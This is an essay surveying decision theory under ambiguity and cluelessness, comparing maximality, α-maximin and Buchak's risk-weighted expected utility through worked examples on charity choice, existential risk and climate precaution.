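Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, begins with a trivial good deed, helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds changes which child they conceive. That child's actions affect still more people, and so on for thousands of years. Greaves argues that these effects neither fade nor cancel out, because each generation contains more altered lives than the last, and the sum of many independent gains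 and losses tends to move further from zero as their number grows. The chance that helping the old lady makes the world better overall is therefore not much more than 50%.

Even so, she thinks this is harmless, because choices depend on expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value calculation, even though the actual effects do not.

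Nets pose a more serious problem, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. There are specific reasons to think their long-run effects are good and specific reasons to think they are bad, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Saving children's lives affects population size, but Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, finds that researchers disagree even about the direction. Some studies suggest that when fewer children die, births fall by enough to offset the lives saved, while others find a smaller response. A larger population might damage the environment or speed up innovation. Foreign funding for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few are not symmetrical, so they don't justify giving each side a probability of one half. Greaves suggests representing this state of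 mind with a set of probability functions, as Buchak does for ambiguity. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

Mogensen applies the set of functions to a seemingly easy choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child. According to GiveWell's 2018 estimates, the Against Malaria Foundation could do as much good as saving a young child's life for $757 to $3,197. But these figures leave out long-run effects. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If bed nets change that risk even slightly, in either direction, the change matters far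 more than the children's lives they save directly.

Mogensen thinks it plausible that at least one function in a reasonable donor's set ranks Make-A-Wish above nets, though he admits he can't prove it. Under maximality, the donor may then give to either. Both gifts would remain permissible even if one were slightly improved, so they aren't equally good. If they were, the improvement would make that gift the better choice. He expects work against extinction to face the same difficulty, because there is little evidence of how well it achieves its aim. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he can't find a convincing decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

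Greaves questions how seriously to take this problem. Choosing a career or deciding whether to have children also involves conflicting reasons with no obvious way to weigh them, yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. Perhaps donors should not feel paralysed either.

### Maximality and α-maximin

Unlike maximality, α-maximin always gives a ranking. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical version of Mogensen's choice that can be used to compare the two rules. Saving a child with nets is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if humanity depletes its resources and 50 if it doesn't. If p is the probability of depletion, nets have an expected utility of 60 − 150p and the wish has an expected utility of 51 − 150p.

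Kollin and colleagues let p range from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor gives nets, but fix it at 0.3 if she grants the wish. The first row of the table shows the result. In the other two rows, the wish is as ambiguous as the nets.

| Probability of depletion | EU of nets | EU of wish | α-maximin (α = 0.25) | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 with nets, 0.3 with the wish | −60 to 15 | 6 | Wish, by 6 to −41.25 | Either |
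| 0.3 to 0.8 with each, varying separately | −60 to 15 | −69 to 6 | Nets, by −41.25 to −50.25 | Either |
| 0.3 to 0.8 with each, always the same | −60 to 15 | −69 to 6 | Nets, by −41.25 to −50.25 | Nets |

The ranking under α-maximin reverses between the first two rows, although nothing about the nets has changed. Ambiguity aversion isn't the only reason the wish wins in the first row, because the range for nets extends only towards harm and even a neutral donor would value them at −22.5. The last two rows differ only in whether the probabilities constrain each other. This makes no difference to α-maximin, which evaluates each act separately, using that act's best and worst cases. Maximality compares the acts on one probability function at a time, so in the last row it requires choosing nets, which are better by 9 on every function.

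The first row seems hard to defend as a description of the real world. If nobody can forecast whether humanity will deplete its resources, the probability is ambiguous whichever charity the donor chooses, and her choice depends on how much her gift might change that probability. Suppose that funding nets rather than the wish might raise or lower it by up to s. At α = 0.25, the donor prefers nets if s is below 0.12. Maximality requires nets only if s is below 0.06, and above that it permits either. With stakes as large as Bostrom's, both thresholds would be tiny. An ambiguity-averse donor would then have a reason to favour charities with few systematic effects on the future, which is an awkward result for someone who wants to do the most good.

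The two rules also differ about human survival. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) argues that people may be entirely ignorant of whether the distant future will be good or bad on balance. He finds that if the evidence for each is symmetrical, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some health charities. An ambiguity-averse donor could even prefer doing nothing to reducing the risk. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, that the expected value of survival may be anything from −100 to 100, and that a programme raises the probability of survival by 0.01. At α = 0.25, she would value the programme at −0.5. If the lower limit were −20, she would value it at 0.1. Maximality permits either funding the programme or doing nothing in both cases. Pettigrew's argument showed that risk avoidance can count against preventing extinction. It seems that ambiguity aversion can too, if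 the worst expectations for the future are bad enough.

Mogensen defends maximality because it doesn't require a preference when the probability functions rank the options differently. He concedes that it can permit a person to waste money, as a case from Elga shows. Suppose the probability of some claim may be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. One bet pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, but maximality permits a person to refuse each in turn. A person who uses α-maximin with α = 0.25 would also refuse either bet on its own, but if she plans ahead she will take both.

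Taking both bets is the kind of hedge Buchak describes, and a clueless donor might look for a similar one. Mogensen observes that if nets do harm by increasing the population, family planning should do good. Suppose that nets have an expected utility of 12 on the functions that favour population growth and −10 on those that count against it, and that family planning has the opposite values. A donor with α = 0.25 would value either gift at −4.5, so she would rather give nothing. Giving half to each has an expected utility of 1 on every function, so it is better than giving nothing under both rules. But Mogensen is unsure whether any family planning programme has well enough established effects and no side effects that would bring the ambiguity back.

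Greaves describes another kind of hedge, in which donors who worry about long-run harm give only part of what they otherwise would. On α-maximin, this makes little sense if the status quo is unambiguous. Halving a gift halves its effects in both the best and worst cases, and so halves its value. Giving half is therefore worse than giving the full amount if the full gift is better than keeping the money, and worse than keeping the money if the full gift is worse.

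### Without a definite set of probabilities

Both rules need a set of probability functions, and it is doubtful that people have one. DiGiovanni suggests in *Should you go with your best guess?* that beliefs may be vaguer than any such set. Mogensen mentions that the set could be fuzzy, with functions belonging to it to different degrees. Without a sharp boundary, it can be arbitrary whether an extreme function counts. *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* raises this objection to maximality, under which a single outlier can overturn a verdict. The problem is at least as serious for α-maximin, because the extremes determine the value of every act. In the second row of the table, raising the upper limit for nets from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers their value from −41.25 to −52.5, and α-maximin then favours the wish.

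There may not even be a complete list of outcomes. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that the possibilities people have thought of are only some of those that matter. The rest go into a "catch-all" of every possible world that the listed hypotheses leave out. People can't simply assume that the catch-all resembles their list, because they didn't sample the possibilities fairly. Someone eager to act may think more readily of the benefits of acting, and what people read and whom they talk to also affect which possibilities occur to them. The listed possibilities are also vague. "The population grows", for instance, covers both wonderful and terrible futures.

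DiGiovanni concludes that an impartial donor should suspend judgement about which acts have better consequences overall. He rejects reducing the range of expected values to a single number because he thinks any way of doing so is arbitrary. This would rule out α-maximin. A defender of Buchak's approach could answer that α expresses an attitude to ambiguity, much as r expresses an attitude to risk, and is not a claim to know the probabilities. But this answer justifies only the weights, and the donor still needs a best and a worst expected utility to apply them to. If she can't say how bad the catch-all might be, she has no worst case to use.

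One possible reply is that the uncertainty is less severe than this. DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and William MacAskill, who don't think that any plausible degree of imprecision undermines the case for longtermism. He answers that they underestimate how badly interventions could backfire. In 2026, *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* invited replies to his argument and said that the argument had so far received "no definitive critique".

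Kollin and colleagues accept the uncertainty but try to keep it from affecting every choice. They propose *bracketing*, which means setting aside the beneficiaries for whom the donor is clueless about which act is better. In their example, she sets aside future generations and compares 10 for the child who gets a net with 1 for the child who gets a wish, so she should give nets. This matches common sense, but the simplest version, which removes such beneficiaries one by one, can rank an act above one that is better however things turn out. A second version, which uses the largest groups of beneficiaries about whom the donor isn't clueless, avoids this problem. Both versions can still rank acts in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues therefore add a way of planning a sequence of choices so that such a circle doesn't lead the donor to give up value for nothing.

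## Should we be ambiguity-averse when we act for others?

So far, the donor's α has been taken as given. Buchak ends the *Utilitas* article by asking which attitudes a donor should have when her only aim is to do good for others. She doesn't answer the question, but she sets out the choices that the answer depends on.

### Whose attitudes count

One choice is whether to treat giving as an individual or a collective enterprise. On the individual view, each donor treats everyone else's behaviour as part of the status quo and asks what her own money adds. Other people's donations are much larger than hers, so the status quo will usually contain a lot of uncertainty. On the collective view, the status quo is how things would go without any of our donations, and we ask what all the money should do together. This choice can change where an ambiguity-averse donor should give. In the earlier example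 of two rival charities, others had given $400 to charity A, and an ambiguity-averse donor hedged by giving her $200 to B. Donors deciding together would split the $600 evenly, which is worth 9 on every probability function, compared with 8.75 for the hedge at α = 0.25.

The other choice is whose attitudes to use. Donors could use their own, adopt those of the people they want to help, or follow an objective standard. Buchak expects the attitudes of both donors and recipients to tend towards caution, because many people avoid both risk and ambiguity, and she thinks there may be a good case for a cautious objective standard too. However, she notes that people are commonly risk-inclined about small probabilities, which would favour existential lotteries.

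There may be a similar exception for ambiguity. Experiments have generally confirmed Ellsberg's prediction for gains, but in some studies of losses most people seek ambiguity. Ambiguity aversion also tends to be weaker when the known chance of winning is low. Programmes against nuclear war and pandemics deal with unlikely losses, so donors' and recipients' actual attitudes may give little support to ambiguity aversion in these cases.

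### The Risk Principle

Buchak has a more definite answer for risk. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), she defends what she calls the Risk Principle. When we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume he is as risk-avoidant as a reasonable person could be. If we know his attitude, we should use it.

Buchak defends this by saying that nobody could then fault the choice as too risky. A carpool driver whose back seatbelts don't work needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk. Buchak admits that she can't explain why people may complain of too much risk but not of too much caution. She relies on the fact that we do treat the two differently.

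The principle has a limit, since looking only at the worst case would be unreasonable. Buchak tentatively suggests that a reasonable person could give the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half, but not much more. At that limit, r(0.5) is about 1/6, as it is when r(p) = p^2.6.

We can't know the risk attitudes of future people, so Buchak applies the principle to climate policy. In her example, an industrious policy allows unlimited emissions and a precautionary one restricts them. For future people, the values are:

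| | Industrious | Precautionary |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic climate change | −10,000, with probability 0.05 | −10,000, with probability 0.01 |
| No noticeable change | 500, with probability 0.95 | 0, with probability 0.99 |
| EU | −25 | −100 |
| REU if r(p) = p^2.5 | −764 | −248 |

Expected utility favours the industrious policy, but a risk-avoidant future person would prefer precaution. With r(p) = pᵏ, this holds for any k above about 1.18. But with r(p) = p^2.5, the same person would choose the industrious policy if its benefit were above about 1,090 instead of 500. Present people lose only 1,000 in a disaster, and they would prefer the industrious policy on either rule. Buchak replies that future people have more at stake and are at least as numerous, so their preferences must count for at least as much. She concludes that we should be very risk-avoidant in decisions whose largest effects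 fall on a large group of future people. She has in mind people living within the next 200 years or so, a much shorter period than longtermists are concerned with.

Buchak (2026) returned to the subject in a conference talk in July. She argued that making a risky choice for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people, and she used this connection to develop principles for choosing when the other person's attitude to risk is known and when it isn't. Her abstract doesn't mention ambiguity.

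### Precaution when the models disagree

The climate paper leaves open what a group should do when probabilities are imprecise, but Buchak doubts that the answer much affects the case for precaution. If every model puts the probability of disaster at or above some threshold, precaution may be the right choice under every model. If it is the right choice under many models but not all, she still thinks precaution is required unless someone can justify using only the most optimistic predictions.

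In her example, suppose precaution cuts the probability of disaster by four-fifths, whatever that probability is. A risk-avoidant person with r(p) = p^2.5 then favours precaution if the industrious policy carries more than about a 2.4% chance of disaster, while someone who maximises expected utility favours it only above about 5.9%. If the models' estimates of that chance range from 3% to 8%, the risk-avoidant person would choose precaution on any of them, so her attitude to ambiguity is irrelevant. If they range from 1% to 8%, she would choose the industrious policy on the lowest estimate, but under α-maximin she would still choose precaution unless her α were above about 0.79.

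In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak goes further and argues that risk avoidance is a better foundation than ambiguity aversion for two cautious principles. One is the Precautionary Principle, on which a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is a reason to take precautions. The other is John Rawls's Difference Principle, which judges social arrangements by how well the worst-off do. According to her abstract, risk avoidance correctly identifies the ethical facts that should matter to supporters of these principles. An example suggests why. If scientists established that the probability of a climate disaster was exactly 5%, any argument for precaution that relied on ambiguity would no longer apply, although the people in danger would have just as much to lose.

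Strict versions of the Precautionary Principle also face a charge of inconsistency, even under ambiguity. The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that they conflict with widely accepted principles of choice, and some defenders replied that his results don't cover deep uncertainty. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends the results to cases where people can't compare all the probabilities or values. In one of Stewart's proofs, the conflict arises because the principle rules out any act that is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe, so accepting such an act even once for its other benefits would violate the principle. Buchak's approach avoids Peterson's original conflict because a risk-avoidant person will accept a higher chance of disaster if the benefits are large enough.

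### Ambiguity aversion and new information

Some economists doubt that ambiguity aversion is rational even for a person acting only for herself. Their main objection is that learning something can reverse her preferences. In Ellsberg's urn, a person with α = 0.25 values f₄, which pays on black or yellow, at 2/3, and f₃, which pays on red or yellow, at 1/2. Suppose she learns that the ball is not yellow. Now f₃ wins only on red and f₄ only on black. If b was the probability of black before the news, the probability of red is now (1/3) / (1/3 + b). Since b could be anything from 0 to 2/3, red now has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black between 0 and 2/3. She now values f₃ at 1/2 and f₄ at 1/6, which reverses her preference. If she had learned that the ball was yellow, the two bets would have been equally good. So she prefers f₄ beforehand even though she would have no reason to prefer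 it once she learned whether the ball was yellow.

This can cost her money. Suppose she holds f₃ and pays a small fee to exchange it for f₄. If the ball isn't yellow, she pays a second fee to change back. If it is yellow, she has paid one fee for nothing. Either way, she would have done better to keep f₃.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that a person who sees such consequences ought to find Ellsberg's choices embarrassing. They count a decision as rational if the person wouldn't regret it after someone had analysed it for her without giving her new information. They also find fault with the ways of avoiding the loss:

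- She could foresee her change of mind. But then she would refuse free information. If she chooses before hearing about yellow, she can have f₄, which is worth 2/3 to her. If she waits, she knows she will end up with f₃, which is worth 1/2.
- She could stick to her original plan. But then her choices would depend on costs she can no longer recover. Suppose she can buy a side bet that pays $100 on yellow. If she learns that the ball isn't yellow, her plan tells her to bet on black if she bought the side bet and on red if she didn't, although it no longer affects what she can win.

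In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that these trade-offs are reasonable. A theory can have any two of three features: allowing every attitude to ambiguity, making choices depend only on what can still happen, and ensuring that people carry out their plans. The person who refuses information does value it, and would accept it if she could commit to f₄ in advance. He adds that theories of risk that depart from expected utility face a similar conflict. REU is one of these theories, so the objection gives no reason to keep Buchak's risk avoidance and drop only ambiguity aversion.

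His defence is less convincing when the chooser is acting for others. Suppose health officials must order one of two vaccines before a pandemic. One works against strains R and Y and the other against strains B and Y, and the strains have the same probabilities as the three colours in the urn. Ambiguity-averse officials would prefer the second vaccine. If they also know they would switch to the first if strain Y were ruled out, they would turn down a free test for that strain. They would have trouble justifying this refusal to the people who need the vaccine.

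Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that economists haven't shown ambiguity aversion to be rational, but he thinks ambiguity itself is real. He starts from preferences that hold only when one act is better on every reasonable probability function, much as maximality does. This avoids the reversal because the person has no preference between f₃ and f₄ either before or after the news about yellow. At both times, f₃ is better than f₄ if b is below 1/3 and worse if b is above it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein don't extend their critique to theories of this kind.

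Nehring himself proposes that rational choice should be robust, and he illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager that is also a problem for α-maximin. There are many rival gods, at most one of whom exists. If one does, following the right faith is worth 9, following a wrong one −11 and living a secular life −10. If none exists, any faith is worth −1 and the secular life 0. Under α-maximin with α = 0.25, someone with no idea which god exists, if any, would value each faith at −6 and the secular life at −7.5, so she would choose a faith. Since nothing favours any particular faith, she might as well draw lots. But if there are 100 faiths, drawing lots has an expected utility of −10.8 if a god exists and −1 if none does, so it is worse than the secular life either way.

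α-maximin counts each faith's best case in its favor, although only one of these best cases can be true. A donor would have the same problem with 100 speculative projects of which at most one can work. Nehring thinks the person should live a secular life when all the faiths are available, and he accepts that the rational choice can depend on which other options there are. If he instead requires that choices not depend on the other options, he arrives at a form of ambiguity aversion that he calls only "semi-rational".

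Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiments as a habit that serves them well when an opponent can manipulate the odds. Donors may well be in that position, because the people who estimate a charity's effect on the risk of war may also be raising money for it. But a donor who discounts their estimates for this reason believes they are too high, and she doesn't need to be ambiguity-averse to believe that.

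### Unknown odds as a burden on others

Under a counterpart of the Risk Principle for ambiguity, we would have to assume the lowest α that a reasonable person could have. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (Jabarian 2019) examines a related view, defended by Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve. Suppose Ann will go blind without treatment. One treatment has a 50% chance of curing her, and another has an unknown chance. Rowe and Voorhoeve hold that facing unknown odds is itself a burden on Ann, so her doctor has a moral reason to choose the first treatment.

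Jabarian objects with a different bet. Someone draws a ball from an urn, puts it back and draws again, and Ann is cured if the colours match. With 50 black and 50 white balls, the chance of a match is 1/2. If the proportion of black balls is an unknown p, the chance is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 1/2. The unknown urn is therefore at least as good whatever it contains, but a doctor who always avoids unknown odds would reject it. This is a good objection to a blanket preference for known odds, but not to α-maximin. If the doctor evaluates the two draws together, the chance of a match ranges from 1/2 to 1, so at α = 0.25 the unknown urn is worth 0.625, more than the known urn's 1/2. Jabarian also doubts that a planner may impose his own caution on Ann if he knows that she would accept an ambiguous treatment. The Risk Principle also makes an exception for people whose attitudes we know.

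### Doing good and making a difference

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, agrees with Buchak that choosing for others differs from choosing for oneself, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that we should reject risk aversion when other people's welfare is at stake and maximise expected welfare. His argument concerns risk, so a donor with a set of probability functions can't use it to decide which expected value to maximise.

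Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues discuss both attitudes in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022). They think that donors who cite ambiguity as a reason to prefer nets over work against extinction are usually averse to ambiguity in the difference they make. The total risk of extinction is already very ambiguous, and they see no particular reason to expect that trying to reduce it makes the total more ambiguous. Buchak's model is an exception, because the ambiguity-averse donor in it cares about the total and still prefers nets. As the earlier pandemic examples showed, a programme can either increase or reduce ambiguity in the total.

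Greaves and colleagues argue that aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes oneself conflicts with benevolence. Imagine two donors who each choose between two urns. The first has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second has red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball from each urn. One donor wins if the ball from the urn she chose is black, and the other if the ball from hers is red. A win saves 10 lives with the first urn and 10.5 with the second. If both choose the second urn, exactly one wins, so together they are certain to save 10.5 lives. But suppose the chance of black in the second urn is between 0.4 and 0.6. A donor with α = 0.25 who looks only at her own contribution values the first urn at 5 lives and the second at about 4.7. Both donors therefore choose the first urn, and together they save only 10 lives.

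The two donors would avoid this loss if each cared about the total, because a donor who expects the other to choose the second urn has good reason to choose it too. They could also avoid it by considering the difference they make together, which is close to Buchak's collective view of giving. Greaves and colleagues discuss this remedy for the parallel problem about risk, but they wonder why the group should include only two donors. Including everyone would lead back to caring about the total.

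Aversion to risk in one's own difference faces a further objection. Suppose that a coin toss determines how well the world goes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Act A | 20 | 10 |
| Act B | 10 | 25 |

Both acts give the world an even chance of 10 or a better outcome, which is 20 with A and 25 with B. But A is certain to add 10, while B is equally likely to add 0 or 25. A donor with r(p) = p² who cares only about what she adds values A at 10 and B at 6.25, so she prefers A even though B is the better prospect for the world. Greaves and colleagues find that aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes need not lead to this mistake. They claim that a wish to make a difference isn't pure benevolence, but not that it is immoral, and they suggest that people may want to make a difference so that their own lives are more meaningful.

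### Deferring to future people

Mogensen questions whether respect for other people's attitudes can support Buchak's conclusion about future generations. He considers two people who each have a welfare of 5. A coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0, so total welfare would certainly rise from 10 to 11. But if each has the risk function r(p) = p², each values the toss at only 2.75 and would rather keep 5. Respecting their attitudes means leaving both at 5, whereas someone who cares only about total welfare would prefer the toss. Mogensen therefore thinks Pettigrew's argument about extinction can't combine maximising total welfare with respecting people's attitudes in this way.

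His other objection is that the ideal fails when our choices affect who will exist. To work out how a person would value a gamble on her own welfare, we need to know her welfare in every possible outcome, and he argues that she has no welfare level in outcomes where she doesn't exist. He considers avoiding this problem by ranking possible populations by how their members would value the gamble if that population existed. But this method can count a prospect as worse merely because it might include an extra person with a life worth living. We could instead consider only people who are certain to exist, but that would leave out most people in the distant future.

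Mogensen writes about risk, but both problems also arise for ambiguity. Suppose the coin is replaced with an event whose probability may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. With α = 0.25 and no risk avoidance, each of the two people values the gamble at about 4.1 and would rather keep 5, although the total is again certain to rise. And if a person has no welfare level in outcomes where she doesn't exist, she has no expected utility on any probability function that gives those outcomes some chance, so α-maximin has no highest or lowest value to combine.
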